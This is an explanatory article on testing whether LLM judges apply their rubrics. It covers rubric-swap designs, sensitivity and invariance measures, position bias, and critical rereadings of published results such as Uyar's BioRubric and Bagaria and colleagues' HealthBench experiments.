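# Verifying that an LLM judge followed the rubric it was given

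## What does it mean for an LLM judge to follow its rubric?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade, compare or classify text or the actions of an AI agent. Developers use judges to check things that no simple program can, such as whether a summary is coherent or whether a coding agent deleted files it should have left alone. Most judges receive a written rubric along with the material, and people who rely on the verdicts usually assume that the judge applied it. That assumption can be wrong without anyone noticing. During training, language models develop a fairly good sense of what people approve of, so a judge can return sensible-looking grades while making little or no use of its rubric.

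*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) popularised the method and described its basic forms. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer. In pairwise comparison, it is given a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either form can include a correct solution for reference. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, while single scores are more likely to drift when the judge model is replaced. In the paper's tests, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

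### Rubrics, answer keys and policies

A specification is any written standard that a judge receives. The most common kind is the rubric, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs. Teachers used rubrics long before AI researchers did, and the distinctions between types of rubric carry over from education. With a holistic rubric, the judge gives one overall judgment. With an analytic rubric, it scores several qualities separately, such as clarity and accuracy. An atomic rubric breaks the standard into separate yes-or-no requirements for the judge to check, such as whether the reply tells the patient to see a doctor and whether it names the right dose.

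Many rubrics also weight their criteria. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) write a rubric as a list of pairs (c, w), where c is a criterion in ordinary language and w is its weight, which is negative if the criterion describes something undesirable. They rightly object that the usual ways of evaluating rubrics conflate the rubric with the judge. Of 48 expert-written rubrics they examined, 10 put more of the score on requirements that a panel of simulated experts considered less essential. A judge that applied one of those 10 perfectly would produce bad grades, so following a rubric is a narrower property than grading well.

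An answer key supplies the correct answer or a model solution. A policy states which requests, replies or actions are allowed, and developers often train a dedicated model, called a guard model, to apply one. In practice, developers combine these kinds of specification. The judge in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, gets the task, a reference solution and an answer, and scores the answer on several dimensions of a legal-grading rubric. The points add up to a total out of 100, which is converted to the German 0-to-18 grade scale.

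LLM judges are most familiar from benchmarks, but their verdicts can also be used to train models. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge checks a model's answer against each rubric item and links the item to a particular reasoning step, and the results feed into the model's training reward. If the judge grades by habit instead of by the rubric items, the model learns to satisfy the habit. Other judges work as monitors. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models score 2,904 coding-agent sessions from 1 to 10 against severity rubrics for failures such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions. A company that adds a prohibition to a monitor's policy needs to know that the monitor will apply it, even when the forbidden action looks harmless by ordinary standards.

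### What following requires

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, write a judge as a function J(x, c) = y, which takes an item x and a criterion c and returns a verdict y. For the judge to follow its rubric, y has to depend on both x and c. A model that fails every answer whenever the word "strict" appears in the rubric doesn't meet this requirement, because its verdict depends only on c. Neither does a model that grades every answer by general polish, since its verdict would be the same under any criterion.

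According to Uyar's *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, a verdict that depends on the criterion should change when the criterion's meaning changes and stay the same when only the wording changes. Suppose a rubric for customer-service replies awards a point if the reply apologises for the delay. Rewording the criterion as "expresses regret that the customer had to wait" should not change the grades. Deducting a point for apologising instead should lower the grade of every reply that apologises and leave the other grades unchanged.

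The definition has two parts, sensitivity and invariance. Sensitivity is how often the verdict changes correctly when the meaning of the specification changes. Invariance is how often the verdict stays the same when only the wording or layout changes. Sensitivity counts only correct changes because a judge that switches from one wrong score to another hasn't followed the rubric. Some changes in meaning also shouldn't change the verdict on a particular item. For example, an answer that fails under both the old and new rubrics should still fail.

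Invariance and sensitivity are each of little use without the other. A judge that passes everything is perfectly invariant but has no sensitivity. A judge that reverses its verdict after any edit, even a moved comma, is perfectly sensitive on yes-or-no questions but has no invariance. Chen and colleagues prove that a judge can in principle have any combination of the two, by constructing one that changes its verdict at random, with a separate probability for each kind of edit. Their version of the test keeps the criterion fixed and edits the item, but the argument extends fairly easily to edits of the criterion. So years of work showing that judges hold steady under harmless changes put no limit on how often they miss a change that matters.

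They also found this gap in their measurements. They edited scientific claims, changing only the style in some cases and making the claim go further than its evidence in others. In settings where judges were at least 90% invariant, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the stylistic edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that altered what the claim asserted. These judges had a fixed criterion, but their verdicts often didn't change when the claims did, which is a separate problem from ignoring the criterion.

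### Understanding the material and applying the rule

A judge has to do two things to reach a verdict, and *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) separates them formally for safety judgments. First the judge identifies the material's category, such as violence and hate, and its level of severity. Then it applies the policy, which maps each combination of category and severity to safe or unsafe. The verdict is g(h(x), s), where h extracts the category and severity from the prompt x, and g applies the policy s to the result. The paper's example is the sentence "women have historically been discriminated against". It belongs to the violence and hate category, but its severity is low because it is neutral information, so the paper's standard policy counts it as safe. A stricter policy that forbids any mention of the category would make the same sentence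 unsafe.

Either step can fail while the other works. Suppose a policy forbids any discussion of alcohol, and a user asks about it in slang that is newer than the judge's training data. The judge may approve the request because it doesn't recognize the word. It may also correctly identify a request as being about wine and approve it anyway, because discussing wine was acceptable throughout its training. Adding a glossary to the prompt fixes only the first mistake.

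Alloula and colleagues found signs that these are different abilities. When they gave 13 judges short explanations of slang and events from after July 2024, the judges' average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose by 0.06. But judges that made more use of such explanations did not reliably adapt better to a changed policy. The correlations were inconsistent and not statistically significant.

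The same division applies outside safety. A judge that has to decide whether a proof is valid must be able to follow the proof, however precise the rubric is. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a maths question in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. The standard of correctness was the same in both conditions, but the reference solution helped GPT-4 understand the answer.

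A single wrong verdict therefore does not show which step failed. Changing the rubric while keeping the material fixed comes closer to isolating the second step, since the judge's understanding of the material should carry over. The separation is imperfect because a new rubric may direct the judge to parts of the answer that it had no reason to examine before, and it may misread those.

### Why agreement with human labels is not enough

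The usual way to validate a judge is to compare its verdicts with human labels. Suppose human graders correctly apply a rubric to mark 100 answers as pass or fail. One model never reads the rubric, but its prior (the verdict it tends to give from its training, whatever the rubric says) happens to match the rubric on 90 answers, so it scores 90%. A second model applies the rubric to every answer but misunderstands one answer in ten, spread evenly, and also scores 90%. The score therefore doesn't show which model followed the rubric.

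Only the 10 answers on which the prior and the rubric disagree can distinguish the two judges. The first judge gets none of them right, and the second gets about nine. The other 90 answers don't show whether the rubric had any effect, and adding thousands more like them would only make the 90% figure more precise. An evaluator can find the informative answers by running the model without the rubric and seeing where its verdicts differ from the labels. An evaluator can also create more of them by reversing the rubric so that every pass becomes a fail. The first judge's accuracy then drops from 90% to 10%, while the second's stays at 90%.

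Real evaluations probably resemble this example more than one would hope. Alloula and colleagues found that judges were about as accurate without a safety definition as with one. Labels can also be predictable from features unrelated to the criterion. In the paper that formalised sensitivity and invariance, Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on surface form alone and compared their output with five public sets of labels. The predictors reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' question set.

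Correcting for chance is sensible, but it doesn't show whether a judge used its rubric. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that their agreement on MT-Bench fell by 33 to 41 percentage points when measured with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement two graders would reach by luck. Yet in the example above, if half the answers pass and half fail, the judge that never reads the rubric has a kappa of 0.8. For comparison, *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* validated its training judge on 664 rubric items at 89.3% agreement with human annotators and a kappa of 0.76. That judge may well have used its items, because atomic criteria often name a specific fact or step, and a model would have trouble guessing whether an answer contains it without reading the criterion. But the agreement figure cannot confirm this,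 and such figures are even weaker evidence for broad criteria like fluency or helpfulness, which a model can judge without a rubric.

Disagreement with humans is also ambiguous, because a judge could lose agreement by following the written rubric exactly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges with human raters on several rubrics and found that the judges differed from the raters in the same direction where the meaning of a score level depended on something outside the text. For example, raters score an English learner's essay against other learners' essays, and a judge that reads the level description literally has no access to that convention. The paper lists literal reading as only one possible cause, along with shared training priors and a tendency to avoid top marks, and its data could not separate them.

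In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) first check whether a judge behaves consistently under equivalent prompts, then examine alignment with human ratings only for judges that pass. This order is reasonable, but the consistency check does not test whether a judge responds to changes in the prompt's meaning, since typos, line breaks and synonyms leave that meaning unchanged.

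### Repeatability and explanations

Repeat-run disagreement is the share of verdicts that differ when the same prompt is run again. It occurs even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable next word. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran seven judges twice on the same prompts at temperature 0, and the two runs gave the same score on 64.3% to 97.7% of items, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Any test that counts changed verdicts needs this baseline. If 20% of verdicts change after an edit to the rubric and 20% also change without an edit, the edit has had no visible effect.

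High repeatability is desirable, but a judge can repeat its prior as consistently as it can repeat a correct application of the rubric. It can also repeat other mistakes, such as position bias, which Shi, Ma and colleagues define in *Judging the Judges* as the tendency to favour solutions because of where they appear in the prompt. Norman and colleagues found two judges in commercial use that had severe position bias even though they gave nearly the same results on a second run (reliability above 0.95). *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges produced highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

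Judges usually give reasons with their verdicts, which Zheng and colleagues counted as one of the method's two main advantages, and these reasons often refer to the rubric by name. But a model could reach its verdict from general taste and then write an explanation that cites criterion three. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) warns that LLM outputs often appear coherent and plausible when they are wrong, which gives judges high "face validity", meaning that they look as though they measure the right thing. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) sensibly measures separately whether the verdict is accurate, whether the written critique supports it, and whether five repeated calls agree. The separate accuracy measurement is needed because a critique can support its verdict when both are wrong.

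A judge's overall verdict sometimes doesn't match the scores it gave on each criterion. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a check called schematic adherence, which fits a statistical model to predict a judge's overall verdict from its criterion scores. Those scores explained between 10% of the variation in overall verdicts (for DeepSeek-R1-32B) and 74% (for GPT-4o-mini). DeepSeek-R1-32B's overall verdicts had very little to do with the criteria, at least in any form that the fitted models could capture.

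### An early test: how much does the rubric add?

If judges use their rubrics, a more detailed rubric should make their ratings closer to those of humans who worked from the same guidelines. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) tested this on eight public datasets with human ratings, covering summaries, conversations, stories, reasoning problems and general question answering. Together, the datasets used 34 criteria, including fluency, coherence, empathy, surprise and logical correctness.

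Each model scored the material under four levels of instruction. At the lowest level, the researchers computed the answer's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, without asking for a judgment. This assumed that good writing is more predictable to a model than bad writing. The generic prompt asked for a quality score from 1 to 5 but named no criterion. The next prompt named the criterion, such as "Logicality", but didn't define it. The full rubric added a definition and a description of every score level. For logicality, the descriptions ranged from a story full of absurdities at 1 to one that complies entirely with common sense at 5. For the three prompted levels, the researchers averaged the scores from 20 responses per item. They then computed the Pearson correlation with the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation.

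| Judge | Perplexity, no prompt | Generic prompt | Criterion name only | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | – | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

For GPT-4-Turbo, the best judge in the group, naming the criterion raised the correlation by 0.054, and adding the full rubric raised it by another 0.001. Across the six models with complete prompted results, naming the criterion raised the correlation by 0.037 on average, and the full rubric raised it by a further 0.017. Murugadoss and colleagues put the overall gain from more granular rubrics at no more than 4%. Phi-3 got worse with the rubric. A seventh model, Prometheus-2, which its developers trained specifically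 for evaluation, did better on perplexity alone (0.333) than with the full rubric in its prompt (0.266).

Perplexity generally did surprisingly well. On criteria about the content and quality of the text, its correlation with human ratings was 0.51, against 0.44 for prompting. On readability, it was 0.731, against 0.341 for the full rubric. Perplexity uses no criteria, yet it beat a judge with detailed instructions. This suggests that, for this sort of quality, people give higher ratings to text that the models' training makes more probable.

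The added detail helped in some cases. On TheNextChapter, a dataset of stories with less conventional criteria, the average correlation rose from 0.193 with the generic prompt to 0.273 with the criterion's name and 0.340 with the full rubric. On the reasoning problems of Roscoe, it rose from 0.294 to 0.349 to 0.392 across the same three prompts. The group of criteria about how engaging a text is gained the most. This is roughly what we would expect if models rely on their priors where those are adequate and benefit somewhat from the rubric where they are not.

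Some failures had nothing to do with instructions. On logical correctness in one dataset, GPT-4's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.68, while those of Llama 3 70B and Phi-3 correlated at only 0.34 and 0.33. The weaker models mostly gave high marks to everything, including solutions that were plainly wrong. Murugadoss and colleagues suspect that a judge has to be able to solve a problem before it can grade a solution. In the terms used earlier, those models failed at the first step, so a better rubric would not have helped.

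The small gains support a weaker conclusion than some later citations draw. Alloula and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that the best judges perform better without any task instructions or rubrics, but GPT-4-Turbo's correlation rose with more instruction, from 0.414 to 0.469, and there was no perplexity score for that model to compare. The experiment also cannot distinguish between two explanations of the result. The models may have made little use of the rubric's details, or they may have used them and given the same scores they would have given anyway, because the rubric described the criteria they already applied to writing. An average correlation can also stay level while many individual scores change.

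The models, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3, are also several generations behind the judges of late 2026, so the figures in the table are no guide to how current judges behave. The more lasting problem is that the design varied how much the prompt said about a standard but never asked for a different one. Later tests change the rubric itself. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criterion while keeping the conversation and the answer the same, and the verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases in one set and 32.2% in another.

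## How does swapping the rubric test whether the judge used it?

In a rubric swap, a judge grades the same material under two rubrics that require different verdicts. If the verdict stays the same, the judge has failed to follow at least one of them. Deleting the rubric is a simpler test, but it has the same weakness as the experiment by Murugadoss and colleagues, which didn't show whether the judges ignored the rubric's details or didn't need them. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), for example, removing the criteria and score levels made no measurable difference to the grades as long as the judges still had the official answer. A swap avoids this ambiguity because a rubric that requires a different verdict can't be redundant.

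### How the test works

Uyar uses groups of prompts called criterion families. Each family has a fixed task, two fixed candidate answers, and four versions of the criterion. The base version makes one candidate the winner. Two paraphrases reword it without changing its meaning, so the same candidate should win. The counterfactual version changes the meaning so that the other candidate should win.

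The judge sees every version twice, once with each candidate first, which makes eight prompts per family. Uyar doesn't just record which letter the judge picks. The method reads the probability that the model gives to "A" and to "B" as its answer, then averages the logarithms for each candidate over the two orders:

S(candidate) = ½ × [log p(its letter when shown first) + log p(its letter when shown second)]

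The candidate with the higher S wins. A difference of a millionth or less is a tie, and ties count as wrong. If a model adds a fixed bonus to whichever answer comes first, the bonus cancels out because each candidate receives it once.

Four measures summarise the results. Let N be the number of families, b the base version, c the counterfactual, and p1 and p2 the paraphrases. Parentheses list the versions the judge gets right, so N(b, c) is the number of families in which it is right on both b and c.

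| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | N(b) / N | Right under the original criterion |
| Group fidelity | N(b, p1, p2, c) / N | Right under all four versions |
| Sensitivity | N(b, c) / N(b) | Of families right at base, the share also right after the meaning changes |
| Invariance | N(b, p1, p2) / N(b) | Of families right at base, the share also right under both paraphrases |

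### The answer-key task and the biography task

Uyar applied the design to two tasks. In QA-Key, each family has a factual question, two one-sentence answers and an official answer key. For a question about the currency of São Tomé and Príncipe, the base key gives the dobra and the counterfactual key gives the Eastern Caribbean dollar. The judge only has to match an answer to the key, although the counterfactual key contradicts a known fact.

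BioRubric removes that contradiction. Uyar used true statements from Wikidata, a public database, to build pairs of two-sentence biographies of the same person. Both biographies give the person's occupation, and each adds a different fact of the same type, such as an award or a field of work. The base version of the rubric gives more weight to one of these facts, and the counterfactual version gives more weight to the other. In a pair about Loretta Graziano Breuning, one biography lists her field of work as happiness and the other lists it as management. Both biographies are true and otherwise alike, so only the weights can determine the winner.

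The swap test needs explicit weights. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, point out that a list of criteria without weights may leave the winner undetermined. In their example, one answer about getting to a campus covers two travel options and their cost, while the other recommends a single option and stays short. With weights of 0.35 on each of the first answer's two strengths and 0.15 on each of the second's, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Exchanging the weights reverses the result, but without weights there would be no correct verdict to reverse.

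Uyar tested two open models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 600 families from each task. The strict prompt in the table is a more forceful instruction to follow the criterion. The last column shows how often the judge picked different candidates in the two orders.

| Task and prompt | Judge | Base accuracy | Group fidelity | Sensitivity | Invariance | Order disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
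| QA-Key, standard | Qwen | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.007 |
| QA-Key, standard | Llama | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.972 | 1.000 | 0.180 |
| BioRubric, standard | Qwen | 0.783 | 0.498 | 0.740 | 0.896 | 0.292 |
| BioRubric, standard | Llama | 0.727 | 0.217 | 0.429 | 0.775 | 0.944 |
| BioRubric, strict | Qwen | 0.863 | 0.670 | 0.849 | 0.927 | 0.203 |
| BioRubric, strict | Llama | 0.577 | 0.132 | 0.399 | 0.676 | 0.998 |

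On QA-Key, both models almost always followed the swapped key. They did much worse on BioRubric, where both had lower sensitivity than invariance; that is, they more often failed to respond to a change in meaning than mishandled a change in wording.

Under the standard prompt, Qwen was right on the base version in 470 BioRubric families, and it never got both the counterfactual and a paraphrase wrong in the same one of these families. Uyar does not discuss this pattern, but it shows up when the proportions are converted back into counts. Qwen got the counterfactual wrong in 122 families, at least one paraphrase wrong in 49, and all four versions right in 299, which adds up to exactly 470. This is what one would expect if Qwen leaned towards one biography in each pair. A lean towards the base winner makes the paraphrases easier and the counterfactual harder, and a lean towards the other biography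 does the reverse.

### What the gap in accuracy can show

Uyar's main measure is the gap between base accuracy and group fidelity, which was 0.285 for Qwen and 0.510 for Llama on BioRubric. The gap is less damning than it sounds, because almost any judge that makes mistakes will have one. Group fidelity counts only the families where the judge gets all four versions right, including the base version, so it can never exceed base accuracy.

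A large gap does not by itself show that a judge ignored the rubric, because random errors can also produce one. Suppose a judge applies every version of the rubric equally well but errs at random, so that it is right 78.3% of the time on each version independently. It would get all four versions right in 0.783⁴, or about 38%, of families, and its gap would be about 0.41. Qwen did better, with a group fidelity of 0.498. At Llama's base accuracy, the same calculation gives about 28%, and Llama scored 21.7%. This calculation is not in Uyar's paper, and it is only a rough comparison because real errors on four versions of one item are unlikely to be independent.

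The gap can also shrink when a judge gets worse. Under the strict prompt, Llama's base accuracy and group fidelity both fell, yet its gap narrowed from 0.510 to 0.445.

Sensitivity separates the two models better. The imaginary judge's sensitivity would equal its accuracy, which is 0.783 for Qwen and 0.727 for Llama. Qwen's measured sensitivity was 0.043 lower than this, and Llama's was 0.298 lower. At 0.429, Llama's sensitivity is below the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin.

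Sensitivity, however, leaves out families where the judge got the base version wrong. In the families that remain, the judge's leaning is more likely to match the base rubric, and where it does, the counterfactual goes against that leaning. A safer measure is the share of all 600 families in which the judge was right on both the base and the counterfactual. By the same kind of arithmetic, Qwen scores 58% and Llama 31%. A judge whose verdict never changes would score zero, and tossing a coin would give 25%, so Llama was barely better than chance.

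Averaging sensitivity and invariance into a single score would not help because, as Chen and colleagues show, a judge that never changes its verdict and one that always does would both get 0.5. They recommend comparing judges' sensitivity at the same level of invariance, because a judge with an adjustable cut-off can trade one for the other. Qwen is ahead on both measures in Uyar's test, so such a trade does not explain its lead.

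### The role of answer order

Llama's BioRubric verdicts depended mostly on which biography came first. Under the standard prompt, it picked the first one 92.2% of the time, and it favoured different candidates in the two orders for 94.4% of the criterion versions. Random noise cannot produce that much disagreement. If a judge picks a particular candidate with probability p in each order, independently, the two picks differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its panel of judges from four model families, which reversed 55.4% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places.

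Llama still had a base accuracy of 0.727 because averaging over the two orders cancels a fixed preference for the first position and leaves whatever weaker preference the model has between the biographies. When the two orders favour different candidates, only one of them can be right, so Llama's accuracy in a single order would have been about 50%. Most people who use a judge take the letter it returns without averaging, so the base accuracy overstates how accurate Llama would be for them.

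Answer order explains only part of Qwen's gap. Its picks differed between orders for 38.8% of counterfactual versions, compared with 29.3% of base versions. One plausible reason is that the counterfactual rubric often goes against the model's leaning, which leaves the two biographies nearly tied and lets order decide. In the 184 families where order didn't change Qwen's picks, the gap was still 0.217.

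Uyar also examined 50 BioRubric failures for each model by hand. For Qwen, Uyar attributed 34 to answer order and 15 to a plain failure to follow the criterion; for Llama, the counts were 36 and 3. These counts probably understate plain failures, because cases that showed both problems were counted as order effects. Uyar is right to conclude that the results don't support the broad claim that judges mostly replace criteria with their own beliefs. But for someone relying on the grades, it makes little difference whether the judge's own leaning or the answer order overrode the rubric.

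### Does a stricter prompt help?

Telling the judge more firmly to follow the rubric helped Qwen but hurt Llama. Uyar's strict prompt closed Qwen's small gap on QA-Key and raised its sensitivity on BioRubric from 0.740 to 0.849. With the same prompt, Llama's accuracy on BioRubric fell to 0.577, and it chose the first biography 99.4% of the time.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested several prompts on GPT-4o, using answer keys that contradict known facts. The replacement key was either a random answer of the same type or a plausible wrong answer. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy GPT-4o lost when the key changed, averaged here over the paper's four question sets.

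| Prompt | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Told to rely only on the key | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| With worked examples | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 39.3 | 7.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, majority of several runs | 41.1 | 5.7 |

The direct instruction removed about a third of the loss for random replacement keys and very little for plausible ones. Step-by-step reasoning helped with plausible keys but made results slightly worse with random ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the model had used its own knowledge to overrule the key.

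GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, and asking it to write out its steps is different from using a model trained to reason. Pan and colleagues' experiments suggest that this difference matters a great deal. For each of five criteria, their prompt stated whether answer A was better, answer B was better or the two were level, so the judge didn't have to read the answers. The judge could name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on at least one criterion, the judge had to report that the rubric did not determine a winner. The prompt prohibited choosing the answer that won the most criteria or inventing weights for them.

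Six open models with no reasoning step handled every clear-cut case correctly, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 cases where the rule forbade it. In 577 instances a model chose the same answer in both orders, and it was always the answer ahead on more criteria, even though the prompt had banned deciding by majority vote. With reasoning on, three models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. Uyar read the models' verdicts directly from the probabilities of "A" and "B", without letting the models reason first, so the BioRubric results may have little bearing on current reasoning judges.

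Pan and colleagues also tested a recent OpenAI model, GPT-6.1-sol, on the full text of the answers. When the prompt did not explain how to handle conflicting criteria, the model named a winner in 176 of 400 presentations of conflicting pairs. When the prompt stated the rule, it never named a winner for these pairs, and it still got all 400 clear-cut presentations right. The verdicts changed with the specification, but the required output format changed too, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

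But a clear rule doesn't guarantee the right verdict. On answers where four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations under the explicit rule. In all 16, the winner followed from the model's own scores on the criteria. The model had applied the rule but judged the answers differently from the raters, so a stricter prompt about the rule would not have fixed the verdicts.

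### Predicting verdicts from the criterion alone

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Bagaria and colleagues, studies the same question using rubrics that people actually use instead of artificial biographies. Most of its tests use HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which clinicians wrote the criteria. Four small models wrote replies to the conversations, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged whether each reply met each criterion.

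The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the reply. The classifier was based on PubMedBERT, a biomedical language model. On criteria held back from training, it reached a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the replies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on passes and the accuracy on fails, so always guessing the more common verdict gives 50%. Other classifiers did about as well, and the effect also appeared on ResearchRubrics, a set of criteria for research questions.

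Even when a judge bases every verdict on the reply, its verdicts can be predictable from the criteria alone, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Most replies to a medical question will probably recommend seeing a doctor, but far fewer will name the right second-line drug and its correct starting dose. Suppose replies meet half of the criteria 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Anyone who can tell the two kinds apart can predict a perfect judge's verdicts with 90% accuracy without reading the replies.

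HealthBench criteria carry between −10 and +10 points, and the negative ones describe faults such as misinformation and harmful suggestions, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). A reasonably competent model will rarely make any particular harmful suggestion, so the correct verdict on such a criterion is usually "not met". *MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives, reports that physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met on one set of HealthBench replies, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time.

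Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty could explain their result. They later call confounding unlikely, partly because the classifier never sees the reply, but it doesn't need the reply to learn which kinds of criteria are hard. It would be more informative to train the same classifier on physicians' verdicts for the same replies. If those verdicts were just as predictable, we could learn nothing about the judge from the original result.

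### Reversing the answers

To control for difficulty, Bagaria and colleagues ran two paired experiments. In one, they kept the conversation and criterion fixed and had another model, Mistral-7B, write one reply that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge passed the good reply and failed the bad one in only 37.7% of the 493 usable pairs.

| Verdicts on the pair | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
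| Good reply passes, bad reply fails | 186 | 37.7% |
| Good reply fails, bad reply passes | 88 | 17.8% |
| Both pass | 107 | 21.7% |
| Both fail | 112 | 22.7% |

The judge therefore passed 59% of the replies written to meet the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it, which is a poor result. But the counts don't suggest that the criterion's wording settled the verdict. If it had, two replies judged under the same criterion would usually have received the same verdict. They did in 44.4% of pairs (the paper's text gives 39.6%, which doesn't match its table), slightly below the roughly 48% expected from unrelated verdicts with these pass rates.

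Ignoring the reply also doesn't easily explain the 88 backwards results, since the judge distinguished between the two replies but got them the wrong way round. Either the judge misread them or Mistral-7B failed to write what the researchers had asked for. A 7-billion-parameter model may well be unable to produce the right drug and dose on request. Bagaria and colleagues checked the pairs by hand but report no independent physician labels.

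### Reversing the criteria

The second experiment, the rubric swap mentioned earlier, used 1,000 conversations and reversed criteria written by Mistral-7B. The verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for replies written by Gemma and 32.2% for replies written by Llama. Bagaria and colleagues treat all the other cases as failures.

In almost all of those supposed failures, the judge failed the reply under both the original and the reversed criterion. This happened in 82.4% of the Gemma cases and 64.7% of the Llama cases. The judge passed the reply both times in only 0.8% and 3.1%. Whether failing both times is a mistake depends on how Mistral-7B reversed the criterion.

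A criterion's logical negation is true exactly when the criterion is false, so every reply meets one of the two, but a reply can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, the negation of "advises the patient to see a doctor" is "does not advise the patient to see a doctor", while its opposite is "advises the patient against seeing a doctor". A reply that never mentions doctors meets the negation but fails both the original and the opposite, so a judge is right to fail it under both.

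Criteria with several parts are easier to reverse incorrectly. The negation of "names the right drug and the right dose" is "gets at least one of them wrong or leaves it out". If the reversed version instead says "names the wrong drug and the wrong dose", a reply with the right drug and no dose fails both versions.

If all the reversals had been exact negations, a correct judge would have passed half of the replies across the two conditions. The published counts imply that this judge passed about 9% for Gemma and 19% for Llama. Either the judge was badly wrong on most items, or many of the reversals were opposites rather than exact negations. The paper doesn't include the labels needed to tell which, so the reported 16.8% and 32.2% can't be used to estimate sensitivity.

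Negated criteria may confuse a judge because a reply can meet one just by leaving something out. The judge prompt in *RuACT* (2026), a paper on training models with rubrics, explains that the reply "Apples are red" meets the criterion "Does not mention strawberries". Criteria that describe faults are also confusing, because meeting one counts against the reply. The prompt for *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, uses several sentences to explain that such a criterion is met when the reply contains the fault. A judge could therefore understand a reversed criterion and still return the wrong label.

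The experiment may also have made the judge look better than it was. It counted every changed verdict as correct, but the paper lists a temperature of 1.0 for all model queries, a setting at which verdicts vary from run to run. There was no repeat run to show how many verdicts would have changed anyway. Figures from Kim and colleagues show how much this matters. After one kind of edit to a rubric, Gemma-4-31B changed 19% of its scores and GPT-5.4 changed 18%. When the researchers repeated the original prompt, Gemma changed 2% of its scores and GPT-5.4 changed 14%, so the edit itself had about four times as much effect on Gemma as on GPT-5.4.

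Bagaria and colleagues write that the problem they found isn't caused by limited model capacity. They tested only one 7B judge from 2024, so they can't know that. Their experiments are a good reason to run rubric swaps on real criteria, but they don't show how often current judges would fail those tests.

### Using criteria that already conflict

Instead of writing a reversed rubric, an evaluator can find answers that people rank differently under different criteria. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) did this for judges that assess answers to questions about images. Annotators compared pairs of answers on one criterion at a time, such as creativity or factual accuracy. For 315 of the 425 prompts, they preferred one answer under one criterion and the other answer under another. Switching between those criteria should reverse the judge's verdict, and the human labels give the correct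 verdict under each.

Xiong and colleagues score judges in three ways. Pluralistic accuracy is the share of answer pairs on which the judge is right under every criterion. Trade-off sensitivity is the share of answer pairs with conflicting criteria on which the judge picks different answers under at least two of those criteria, even if it gets them the wrong way round. The conflict matching rate is the share of pairs of conflicting criteria for which both verdicts are right.

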